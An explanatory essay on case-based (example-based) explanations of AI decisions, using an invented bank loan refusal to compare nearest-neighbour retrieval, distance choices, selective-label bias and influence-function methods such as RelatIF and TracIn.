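# Explaining a decision by similar past cases, and why that may not be enough to judge a single decision

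## Explaining a decision by similar past cases

A case-based explanation, often called an example-based explanation, supports an AI system's output by showing one or more similar past cases. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by the results.

In an invented example, a woman who earns €40,000 a year and has been in her job for two years applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's system recommends refusal and shows a loan officer that, of the ten most similar past applicants, seven defaulted and three repaid. The officer is the reviewer, the person who must accept, question or reject the recommendation in this single case. The applicant is the affected person.

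The recommendation comes from a trained model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs fit earlier examples, called training cases. Here, each training case consists of a description of a past applicant (income, years in the job and so on) and a label, repaid or defaulted. After training, most kinds of model estimate a new applicant's risk from that applicant's figures without looking up the training cases. To show the officer ten past applicants, the bank needs a second procedure that retrieves them from its files. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe a model paired with such a procedure as twin systems.

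An explanation can cover the whole model or one output. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives a loan example of each. "Every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan" is a global explanation, because it describes how the model works in general. "The bank refused this loan because of a low income" is a local one. An officer reviewing a single case mainly needs a local explanation, which can take several forms.

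Feature attribution, often done with SHAP, assigns each input a share of the output. For example, the applicant's two years in the job counted most towards refusal, and the income of €40,000 counted a little against it. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the output. With five years in the job, the applicant would have got the loan. A case-based explanation describes other people, seven in ten of whom defaulted.

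Dodge (2022), in *Position*, an essay against case-based explanation, uses geometry to distinguish it from counterfactual explanation. Each applicant is a point, and the model is a boundary between approvals and refusals. A counterfactual relates the applicant to the boundary, while a case-based explanation relates her to the other points and makes almost no use of the boundary. The officer therefore learns what happened to similar applicants, but not which of the applicant's figures determined the result or how close she came to approval.

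The cases can take different forms. Dodge quotes a count from an experiment on predicting reoffending, in which the training data included ten people identical to a defendant named Iliana, six of whom had reoffended. Another of his examples, from car insurance, describes one past customer, Claire, who was 38, had driven for 18 years, and had an accident the following year. Poché and colleagues add prototypes, which are typical members of a class, and real cases that are close to the present one but received the opposite output.

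### Resemblance and influence

Fresz and colleagues explain a loan refusal by past cases roughly as follows: the bank rejected the loan because similar applicants in the training data defaulted. They class this as data attribution, which traces an output to the training cases that contributed to it. But similar applicants may have defaulted without their cases contributing to the refusal.

A past applicant resembles the present one if their descriptions are close under some measure of distance. A past applicant influenced the output if removing that file from the training data, or giving it more weight, would have changed the output. For example, a man who earned €150,000 and had twenty years in his job might still have defaulted. He looks nothing like the applicant, but such an unusual case can shift the whole function and raise her estimated risk. A defaulter who matches her almost exactly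 may have had almost no influence, because the remaining files would have produced nearly the same function.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured the overlap between the training images with the highest estimated influence on a prediction and the nearest neighbours, the stored images at the smallest distance from the image being classified. The overlap was between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent in a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and about 1 per cent in a neural network that recognises objects.

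Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, report a similar gap in language models. They compared 12 methods across seven models and five tasks and found negligible correlation between influence-type rankings and rankings by text similarity. They advise against substituting one for the other, but say that simpler classification tasks may behave differently. A loan model performs a task of that simpler kind, but so does the digit classifier, for which the lists barely overlapped.

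Some measures of similarity do not depend on the model at all. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tests measures by comparing a well-trained model with one whose numbers are random. If a measure uses only the raw inputs, both models yield the same list of similar cases, so the list cannot reflect what either model did. With such a measure, the officer would see the same seven defaults and three repayments whether the bank's model was excellent or worthless. Some measures that use the model's internal representation of each case passed the test.

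Dodge takes the stricter view that retrieved cases give a faithful account only when the model itself computes its output from the closest stored cases, using nearest neighbours or a similar method. He notes that such models made up at most 3.3 per cent of submissions in a 2021 survey of competitions on the data-science platform Kaggle.

One remedy is to claim only that the past cases are similar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with a tool that retrieves training texts whose internal representation is close to that of the output. The paper states that this is similarity and not causation, since a claim of influence would require estimating what retraining on different data would have done. The bank could likewise drop the word "because". "Seven of ten similar applicants defaulted" is a fact about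 applicants, and it may help the officer regardless of what happened inside the model.

### Past decisions and past outcomes

How much that fact helps depends on whether the bank recorded past outcomes or past decisions. Here it recorded an outcome, that the seven applicants defaulted. If the screen had shown instead that the bank refused seven of the ten, the officer would have learned only how colleagues had acted, rightly or wrongly.

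The past decisions used to explain a new one may themselves be biased. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications and trained it on admission files from earlier years. The people who had made those selections were biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports, based on applications to a master's programme, that models trained on past evaluations can inherit and amplify the evaluators' bias. A reviewer who sees several similar refusals from such a record may mistake the evaluators' repeated error for a pattern in the applicants.

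Outcomes are better evidence, but they are missing for everyone the bank turned away. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes that the data come from the same decision system one hopes to improve.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how many outcomes can be missing, using 2012 records from the American lender LendingClub. The records contain 53,367 issued loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants, 86 per cent of the total, would have repaid. The lender's minimum that year was a score of 660 on FICO, a common American credit score, and every issued loan in the records met it. An applicant with a score of 640 would have had many similar predecessors, but none with both a comparable score and a known outcome.

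If the bank in the example has a history like LendingClub's, it chose to lend to all ten people on the screen. Earlier officers may have approved some of them for strengths that weren't recorded in the data, such as a relative willing to guarantee the loan. Their record would then be a poor guide to an applicant without such a relative. The same problem affects tests of the models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which evaluating a credit model only on approved borrowers misrepresented its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

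Estimating the missing outcomes does not solve the problem. When a judge denies bail, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have appeared in court. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) tests five methods of treating such cases on data from Pennsylvania, with three kinds of model. All five methods rested on assumptions that no one can verify, and the choice of method sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did.

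### From case-based reasoning to case-based explanation

Reasoning from stored cases is older than most of the models it now helps explain. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace its roots in AI to Roger Schank's work on memory. The first system they count as a case-based reasoner is CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. In one of their examples, a financial consultant working on a credit decision remembers another company that was in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan.

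They describe the method as a cycle:

1. *Retrieve* the most similar past case or cases.
2. *Reuse* what those cases contain to propose a solution to the new problem.
3. *Revise* the proposal: test it, by trying it in the real world or having a teacher evaluate it, and repair it if it fails.
4. *Retain* whatever is likely to help with future problems.

For the consultant, revision might mean noticing that the earlier company had no orders while this one has a full order book, and recommending a smaller loan instead of a refusal.

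Aamodt and Plaza also expected a typical case to contain more information than a list of values with a class attached. They used the term instance-based reasoning for methods that run on large numbers of such lists. The bank's records are of this simpler kind if they give only an income, a length of service and a result for each past applicant.

The psychological argument for cases is that people already think with them. Aamodt and Plaza cite studies in which learners used past cases as models, and others in which experts relied on them too. Researchers still build on the idea: *CoAX* (2026) models the users of AI explanations as people who retrieve remembered examples, the closer and more recent ones more readily. Common-law lawyers argue from precedent, as *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) points out, on the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment.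 (The same paper adds that an explanation should ideally address why one outcome prevailed over another, which a set of similar cases does not do by itself.)

A case-based explanation should therefore need little training to read, and some evidence supports this. *Comparables XAI* (2026) refers to earlier studies in which examples outperformed feature attribution and other formats because users found them intuitive. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report that similar cases gave users more confidence in a model's predictions than lists of contributing features did. But confidence is an imperfect measure of success, because a reviewer can feel as confident about a wrong recommendation as about a right one.

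The stronger argument is probably that past cases are concrete evidence that a reviewer can inspect. Poché and colleagues stress that real training cases are plausible by definition, whereas artificially generated examples may describe people who could not exist. The officer can open the seven files. If five of those borrowers worked for one employer that has since closed, the officer has a good reason to discount them, which a risk score alone would not have revealed.

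Barshan and colleagues give a real example of this kind of discovery. Their network had classified a picture of a red truck as a car. They looked up the training images that had most influenced the result, using a measure that gives less weight to images with a large effect on the model as a whole, and found red cars of similar shape and shade. Anyone who sees those images can guess what went wrong. The example supports choosing cases by influence rather than by resemblance alone, but the benefit comes from having actual cases to look at.

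Dodge objects that case-based explanation includes only two of the cycle's four steps, retrieval and reuse. The bank's system retrieves ten applicants and applies their results to the eleventh without testing whether those results still fit. A supporter could reply that the loan officer now does the revision, taking the teacher's role. That reply is fair if the ten cases give the officer enough information to do this, but Fresz and colleagues suspect that they may not.

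One doubt is that the same ten applicants might be cited for dozens of other refusals, and so explain too little about this one. The other is that the officer still has to work out what the ten share with this applicant, how she differs from them and whether the difference matters. That may be most of the work the explanation was supposed to save.

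## Retrieving cases by similarity

The ten applicants on the loan officer's screen come from a search that ranks the bank's stored cases by their similarity to the present one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Represent each case as a list of numbers, such as income and years in the job.
2. Choose a distance, a formula that turns two such lists into a single number. The smaller the number, the more similar the cases.
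3. Calculate the distance from the present case to every stored case, and rank the stored cases from nearest to farthest.
4. Show the first *k* cases with their outcomes. In the bank's system, *k* is ten.

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea of predicting from nearest neighbours to the *Book of Optics*, where the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen used it to explain how people recognise objects. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, given enough data, the method's error rate is at most twice the lowest achievable. But someone has to choose how to represent cases and measure the distance between them, and Chen and Shah note that practitioners often do this ad hoc. A poor choice can make prediction impossible. When the neighbours serve as an explanation, the same choice determines which past applicants the officer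 sees.

### Choosing a distance

A common formula is the weighted Euclidean distance. For two cases *a* and *b*, each described by *n* numbers, it is

d(a, b) = √( w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)² )

Each weight *w* sets how much a difference in that number counts. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary straight-line distance between two points.

Suppose the bank's files contain two past applicants, A and B, and the screen has room for only one of them.

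| | Income | Years in the job | Outcome | Distance without scaling | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present applicant | €40,000 | 2 | unknown | | |
| A | €42,000 | 9 | repaid | 7.3 | 1.76 |
| B | €52,000 | 2 | defaulted | 12.0 | 0.80 |

Income is measured in thousands of euros and every weight is 1. A differs from the applicant by 2 in income and 7 in years, so the distance is √(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3. B differs by 12 in income and 0 in years, so the distance is 12.0. A is nearer, so the officer sees the case of A, who repaid.

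This result depends on the units. The formula treats €1,000 of income as equal to one year in the job only because the bank records income in thousands and service in years. If the bank recorded service in months, A would differ by 84 instead of 7, and B would be nearer.

Analysts often remove this dependence by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the values, which measures how widely they are spread. With standard deviations of €15,000 and four years, A's distance is √((2/15)² + (7/4)²) = 1.76 and B's is 12/15 = 0.80. B is now nearer, so the officer sees B, who defaulted.

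Scaling in this way makes one year in the job worth €3,750 of income. Case A is retrieved if a year is valued at less than about €1,690, and case B if it is valued at more. Standard deviations don't show which value is right, because they measure how much applicants vary, not how strongly income or length of service predicts default. The officer sees only the retrieved case and its outcome. Showing ten cases makes the explanation depend less on any one of them, but a different weighting may still retrieve a different ten.

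*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a user who can't understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other. The paper also asks how similar two cases must be, at a minimum, for one to explain the other. A search for the ten nearest cases always finds ten, however far away they are, and Poché and colleagues warn that where data are sparse, the nearest cases may be too distant to be relevant. Showing the distance would help only a little, because an officer who reads "0.80" would also need to know whether most applicants have a neighbour at 0.1 or at 3.

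Neighbours at least make a bad distance measure easier to detect. Chen and Shah recommend looking at the neighbours of cases that a nearest-neighbour method got wrong, since these often suggest a better representation or distance measure. A developer can do this with many cases whose outcomes are known, but the officer has only one applicant, whose outcome is still unknown.

### Searching inside a neural network

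Neither distance in the table depends on the bank's model. If the cases are supposed to explain the model's recommendation, the search should use something the model has learned.

One way to find similar cases is to compare a neural network's internal representations of them. The network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and calculates its output from the list produced by the last hidden layer. Poché and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and colleagues with proposing to measure the distance between two cases using these last-layer lists instead of the raw inputs. If a trained network treats nine and fifteen years in a job as equivalent when predicting default, two applicants who differ only in that respect will lie close together in the last hidden layer. However, the numbers in a hidden layer aren't labelled with what they represent, so the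 officer can't check whether the resemblance concerns income, length of service or some mixture of the two.

Another way is to keep the named inputs and take their weights from the network. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, traces this approach to a South Korean group that began pairing networks with case retrieval around 1999. The survey distinguishes global weights, which are the same for every case, from local weights, which vary by case. Local weights suit a model in which two extra years of service matter a lot for a new employee but hardly at all for someone close to retirement.

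Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, used this approach in a twin system, which pairs a model with a separate search for cases. Their preferred search compares the contributions of inputs. In a model that simply adds up points, an input's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the bank's model gives 0.1 points for every €1,000 of income and 0.5 points for every year in the job, and recommends approval from 6.5 points upwards. The applicant gets 4 points for income and 1 for service, 5 in all. A gets 4.2 and 4.5, or 8.7 in all, and B gets 5.2 and 1, or 6.2. If the search measures distance using these points, B is 1.2 from the applicant and A is 3.5, so it retrieves B. One year now counts as much as €5,000, a rate that comes from the model rather than from the bank's choice of units. The model would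 refuse both the applicant and B, but approve A.

In a neural network, the weight of an input can change from one applicant to the next. Kenny and Keane therefore use feature-attribution methods to estimate each input's contribution separately for every case. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), the resulting neighbours tend to be cases that the network puts in the same class and for which similar features were important.

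Kenny and Keane tested the method by making predictions from the nearest neighbours and counting how often these matched the network's. On seven tabular datasets, an unweighted search agreed with the network 91.1 per cent of the time on average, and the best contribution-based search 99.0 per cent. On the credit-default dataset, the figures were 97.1 and 99.0 per cent, so there was little room for improvement. On images, agreement rose from 84.9 per cent with a search on the network's internal activations to 99.6 per cent with contributions.

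Kenny and Keane obtained these scores after removing, for the test, the training cases that the network had misclassified. With those cases left in, agreement was lower, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. In a bank, the misclassified cases would include people who repaid after the model had predicted default, and an officer might particularly want to see them. Agreement on the answer also doesn't prove agreement on the reasons. Kenny and Keane place twin systems closer to justification (giving some evidence for an output) than to transparency (describing how the system reached it). Poché and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether feature attributions capture a network's internal process. The same doubt applies to a search based on attributions.

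### Similar to the model and similar to a person

A search can follow the model closely and still return cases that a reviewer doesn't recognise as similar. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed how much harm this can do in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. They trained a network that told butterflies from moths with 97.5 per cent accuracy. Crowdworkers then classified the images without seeing the network's answer. Each image appeared beside one butterfly and one moth from the training data.

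Participants were less accurate when the two examples were the nearest ones in the network's representation (60.5 per cent correct) than when they were a butterfly and a moth picked at random (77.5 per cent).

Liu and colleagues then trained one network both to classify the images and to reproduce 4,000 human judgements about which of two images looked more like a third. Participants' accuracy rose to 95.3 per cent with neighbours from this network. In a second experiment, laypeople tried to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. They scored 63.8 per cent with the ordinary network's neighbours, 65.9 per cent with random examples (a difference that could easily be chance) and 79.1 per cent with neighbours from the network trained on human judgements.

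Both tasks depend on how things look, and the participants were not experts. A loan officer compares labelled figures and can see that B earned more than the applicant, but she can't see which figures made B count as similar. Poché and colleagues illustrate the problem with two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. Likewise, an officer may assume that the bank's system retrieved A because of the similar income when it gave most weight to something else.

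Liu and colleagues' network uses the same representation to make a prediction and to pick the similar cases that explain it. This requires collecting thousands of human similarity judgements for each new task. It would be easier to train a separate model on human judgements and use it only to pick the cases, but Liu and colleagues warn that this would be "persuasion rather than justification", because the cases would look convincing but come from a representation that played no part in the prediction.

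*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap on broader material by asking people and vision models which of three images was the odd one out. When the images came from broadly different categories, the models matched people's majority choice between 36 and 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Agreement among people was 62 per cent. One model placed lizards close to plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Further training on simulated human judgements raised the models' scores to between 66 and 69 per cent, so much of the gap can be closed.

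People's judgements of similarity change with the situation. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that no fixed distance could reproduce these judgements, partly because they depend on context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances fit them very well if the weights change with the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) built that idea into vision models in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. In one example, the task is to pick the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed distances picks the dog, since the other two are vehicles. People who saw the three beside a picture of a deer picked the canoe, and so did a model that adjusted its weights to the deer. Across the tests, accounting for context improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15 per cent.

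Similarity also depends on context in credit decisions. Two applicants with the same income but very different job histories may be similar for a six-month loan but quite different for a twenty-year mortgage. A bank that uses the same weights for both products will retrieve the same neighbours for an applicant in either case.

Reviewers may also disagree about which cases are similar. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more similar, and compared their answers with those of 12 embedding models, which turn texts or images into lists of numbers for search systems. The text models matched people's answers on 57 to 69 per cent of comparisons, and the models that handle both text and images on 52 to 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But on comparisons judged by exactly two people, the two gave the same answer only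 53 per cent of the time. The researchers had paired the items at random, so many comparisons probably had no obvious answer. Even so, a distance measure that fits one loan officer's sense of similarity may not fit another's.

Some evidence also suggests that the nearest cases are not the most useful ones to show. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) had 98 people assess a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. One group saw the three nearest neighbours from a twin system, and the other saw three typical examples of the digit the network had predicted. The typical examples were farther from the image in question (6.87 on average, against 4.92) but made the network's mistakes easier to notice. On a five-point scale of correctness, participants rated wrong readings 2.49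 with typical examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours, while their ratings of correct readings hardly differed.

An example from Kenny and Keane suggests why. Their network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest cases were zeros that looked rather like sixes. Such cases help a developer understand the mistake, but they may also lead a reviewer to accept it, because the 6 no longer looks out of place beside three oddly shaped zeros.

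### What a distance means for the decision

Better weights would not resolve Dodge's objection that the same distance can matter a great deal in one part of the data and not at all in another, depending on how close the case is to the model's decision boundary.

The bank's points model shows this. The applicant has 5 points and needs 6.5, so three more years in the job would get her the loan. Another applicant with the same income and fifteen years in the job has 11.5 points, and with three years fewer would still have 10. Three years decide the first case and are irrelevant to the second. An officer who learns that a past applicant was "within three years" of the present one can't tell which situation applies, because the retrieved cases don't show where the boundary is. (Some systems deliberately choose cases near the boundary for this reason. And in a model that really decides by its nearest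 neighbours, the distance at least has a direct role in the decision.)

Dodge also observes that neighbours are more likely to share one label when a case is far from the boundary. If any bank would refuse an applicant, her ten nearest neighbours will tend to be all defaulters, while an applicant close to the boundary will have a mix. The explanation therefore tends to look strongest in clear cases, where the officer needs the least help.

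In Dodge's account, each missing feature is a lost dimension, and projecting the cases onto the remaining dimensions distorts the distances between them and can change the order of the neighbours. Suppose that the applicant and A had no debts but B owed €60,000, and that the standard deviation of debt among applicants is €20,000. If the bank recorded debts, B's scaled distance would rise from 0.80 to 3.1 while A's would stay at 1.76, making A the nearer case again. Because the bank doesn't record debts, its system presents B, who may have defaulted for a reason that doesn't apply to the applicant.

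In chess, the position on the board contains everything relevant, and similar positions often call for similar moves. This is rarely true of decisions about people. In the car insurance example, Dodge says that alcohol consumption and risk tolerance could help predict insurance costs but don't appear in the explanation. He adds that they shouldn't necessarily be collected.

He accepts that missing features probably harm every kind of explanation, but expects them to harm case-based explanation more because it relies on distance. This seems only partly right. A feature attribution can't include debts that the model never received, and it gives the officer nothing further to look into. But a retrieved case is a real person, whose file may contain a letter about the €60,000. The officer could then set B aside, though she still wouldn't know about A, whom the search had ranked too low to appear.

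### When the cases contradict the prediction

Retrieved cases can also contradict the prediction they are meant to support. Hanawa and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies an image as a cat because a similar image was a dog. They tested how often the nearest training case belonged to the class the model had predicted. The average was 61.5 per cent using distance between raw inputs and 88.0 per cent using distance in the last hidden layer.

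A third measure, which compares the adjustments that two cases would cause in the model during training, reached 99.6 per cent. But it calculates those adjustments from the stored case's label and the new case's predicted label, so some of the agreement is built in.

Contradictions can occur even among identical cases, so a badly chosen distance isn't their only cause. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), the study of reoffending that included the defendant Iliana, found such contradictions. The team used 4,222 records from Florida to train a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a contribution from each feature and converts the total into a probability. The features were race (two groups), age (five bands), type of charge (two), number of prior convictions (five bands) and whether the person had juvenile convictions. These features allow only 200 different profiles,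 so a new defendant often had many exact matches in the training data. The explanation gave the percentage of these matches whose outcome agreed with the prediction.

For 16 per cent of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people in the model's training data had the outcome it predicted. For 24 per cent, a group that partly overlaps with the first, the share was between 45 and 55 per cent, which gives little reason to predict either outcome.

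No choice of weights could have prevented this, because the distance between identical cases is zero under any weighting. The likely cause is how the model combines features. It may have learned that being young and having many prior convictions each raise the risk, and so predict reoffending for a young defendant with many convictions. If most of the few people with exactly that profile did not reoffend, the model cannot record the exception because it has no separate term for that combination.

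The model may still be right. Even if only five of twelve identical people reoffended, the true rate for such people could be above half. The model estimates that rate using thousands of other records. But the reviewer can't tell whether the twelve are a statistical accident or a real exception that the model missed.

Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting and attributes them to describing a model as if it compared neighbours when it doesn't. They may still be useful because, as Dodge and colleagues note, a low percentage of supporting cases shows that a prediction lies close to the boundary. A reviewer who sees that only 42 per cent of identical people had the predicted outcome has good reason to take more care, which a bare recommendation would not have given her.

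A designer can easily remove the contradictions by changing how the search selects neighbours. Dodge lists three ways to gather them: take every case within a fixed distance, the nearest *k* whatever their labels, or the nearest *k* with a particular label. If the bank used the third method and searched only among past defaulters, the officer would see ten defaults out of ten for every refusal, including the mistaken ones. She can learn something about the applicant from seven defaults in ten only if the search could also have returned people who repaid.

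## Finding the training cases that influenced a decision

A similarity search can't show whether a past applicant's file influenced the bank's model. To find out, the bank has to ask what the model would have predicted for the present applicant if it had been trained without that file. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a method from statistics to answer this question for modern models with little computation.

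The direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The bank removes one case from the training data, retrains the model and measures how much the output for the applicant changes. It then restores that case and repeats the process for each of the others. With 50,000 training cases and one minute per training run, this would take about 35 days. For a large language model, *Under the Influence* (2026) calls retraining once per training case infeasible.

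### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how leaving a case out of training would change the model, without retraining it. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits a case's label. If the model gave a past applicant a 5 per cent risk of default and he defaulted, the loss on his case is high. Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, to make the average loss over all *n* training cases as low as possible.

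The estimate for a training case *z* takes three steps:

1. *The gradient of the training case.* This is a list, written g(z), with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on *z* rises as that parameter increases. Every training case pulls the parameters towards values that would lower its own loss, and at the end of training these pulls cancel out. Deleting *z* removes one of them and leaves an imbalance of g(z)/n.
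2. *The inverse Hessian.* The parameters now move until the remaining pulls balance again. The Hessian, H, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters, and so how strongly the other cases resist a move in each direction. The new balance comes at a shift Δ for which HΔ = g(z)/n, so the shift is Δ = H⁻¹g(z)/n. With a single parameter, a gradient of 2, a curvature of 4 and 1,000 training cases, the shift would be 2 ÷ 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005.
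3. *The gradient of the present case.* This list shows how sensitive the loss on the present applicant is to each parameter. Multiplying it by the shift, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the estimated change in her loss.

Together, the steps give

influence of *z* on the present case ≈ g(present) · H⁻¹ g(z) / n

A positive result means that the model would fit the present case less well without *z*, so *z* supported the output. The formula needs a label for the present applicant, whose outcome nobody knows yet. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) allows any label here, so the bank can use the model's predicted label.

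The Hessian is the hardest part to compute, because for a model with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Instead of computing it in full, Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the present case's gradient once per decision. Each training case then takes only one quick multiplication. They checked their estimates by deleting images and retraining. For a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

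Some of the cases the method finds would surprise a reviewer. Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise one particular fish were pictures of dogs.

TracIn estimates the same kind of effect without the Hessian. It multiplies the gradients of the training case and the present case at several snapshots of the model saved during training, then adds up the results. Datamodels use retraining, but share the retrained models across all cases. A developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, records how each one performs on the present case, and fits a linear formula that predicts this performance from which cases were in the subset. A training case's weight in the formula is its influence. TRAK is a faster version that avoids most of the retraining.

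### One outlier behind many decisions

The first two steps of the influence function don't involve the present applicant. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) splits the formula into a factor that depends on the case to be explained and a factor that is the same for every case. So if deleting a file would shift the parameters a lot, that file will tend to score highly for almost every applicant.

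Large shifts usually come from cases that the model fits badly. In a logistic regression, a training case's gradient is its list of inputs multiplied by the model's error on it. Suppose the model estimates a 3 per cent risk of default for the man who earned €150,000 and had twenty years in his job. He defaulted, so the error is 0.97. For a more typical defaulter with an estimated risk of 60 per cent, the error is only 0.40. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in ordinary least-squares regression, a single outlier can move the fitted line by any amount.

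A model with two parameters can show how this affects an explanation. Deleting outlier O would shift the parameters by (8, 6), and deleting an ordinary case T would shift them by (1, 0.4), in arbitrary units and ignoring signs. The model has refused two applicants, whose gradients are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3). O's score for the first applicant is 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.2 = 5.2.

| | Shift | Length of shift | Score, first applicant | Score, second applicant | Score ÷ length, first | Score ÷ length, second |
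|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | (8, 6) | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| T | (1, 0.4) | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

The plain scores rate O about nine or ten times as influential as T for both applicants. If the screen has room for only one case, it shows O both times, and the loan officer learns nothing about the applicant in front of her.

Barshan and colleagues designed RelatIF to correct this. One version divides each score by the length of the shift, as in the last two columns, so the score depends on the shift's direction rather than its length. T's shift points in exactly the same direction as the first applicant's gradient, so T now scores slightly higher than O for her. O still scores higher for the second applicant, which is reasonable because RelatIF only removes the advantage outliers get from their size, without excluding them.

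Barshan and colleagues looked up the most influential training image for each of 10,000 handwritten digits. Plain influence functions returned only 2,704 different images, while RelatIF returned 8,582. The model gave the correct label an average probability of 17 per cent on the images returned by plain influence functions, so it got most of them wrong. The average was 93 per cent on the images returned by RelatIF.

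In a test on surnames, a network correctly classified Vasyukov as Russian. The training names with the most plain influence included Tokovoi, Nasikan and Jugai, which are Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Haryukov and others with the same ending as Vasyukov. Most people could guess from RelatIF's list why the network chose Russian, which hardly anyone could do from the first list.

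Barshan and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked training digit for each of 100 test images and retrained. Deleting the digit ranked first by plain influence raised the loss on the test image by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for RelatIF. Plain influence's deletions also moved the parameters about ten times as far. The digits ranked first by RelatIF therefore had most of the same effect on the individual decision, with much less effect on everything else.

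But both effects on the decision were tiny. In a loan model with the same kind of loss, a 0.0106 rise in the loss would reduce an estimated default risk from 60 per cent to 59.4 per cent. Even the most influential of thousands of cases may have made almost no difference, so saying that the bank refused the applicant "because of" that case would mislead an officer.

### What a more specific list leaves out

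A more specific explanation may be less faithful. If O shifted the whole model, it is part of the reason for both refusals, so an explanation that leaves it out is less complete, though easier to relate to the applicant.

*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) compares plain influence functions, RelatIF, datamodels and TracIn, with attention to class outliers, which are training cases that look partly like members of another class. When each explanation of an image classification listed five examples, two randomly chosen explanations had an overlap of 0.14 under plain influence functions, 0.06 under datamodels and 0.03 under RelatIF, where 1 means identical lists. RelatIF's examples also resembled the classified image more closely.

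To test faithfulness, the team planted rules in a collection of text messages, such as a rule that every message in French is spam. After checking that the model had learned each rule, the team counted how many of the examples shown for an affected message were also covered by the rule. The share was 80 per cent for plain influence functions, 75 per cent for datamodels and 30 per cent for RelatIF. Messages that followed or broke a planted rule often had a high loss, and RelatIF ranks high-loss messages lower.

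A bank could run into the same problem. If a clerical error had marked every borrower at one branch as a defaulter, the model might learn to refuse applicants from that branch. The files that caused this would include badly fitting ones from borrowers with sound finances. RelatIF might well show an officer ordinary defaulters instead, which would make the refusal look better founded than it was.

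The two studies don't contradict each other, because Barshan and colleagues measured the effect of deleting single cases, while Nematov and colleagues measured whether the examples revealed a rule. Nematov and colleagues conclude that outliers should stay in the explanations of cases that are ambiguous in a similar way. That seems right, but it requires a method that can recognise such cases, and neither dividing the scores by length nor leaving them unchanged does this.

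### Explaining a class instead of a case

Representer points, which *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, can fail in a more extreme way. The method rewrites the network's score for the present case as a sum with one term per training case:

score(present) = α₁ K(1, present) + α₂ K(2, present) + … + αₙ K(n, present)

K measures how closely the two cases match in the network's last hidden layer. The weight α is large for training cases that the model fits badly, and it does not depend on the present case. The calculation uses only the last layer, so it takes much less computation than an influence function. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the two methods are equally good at finding wrong labels.

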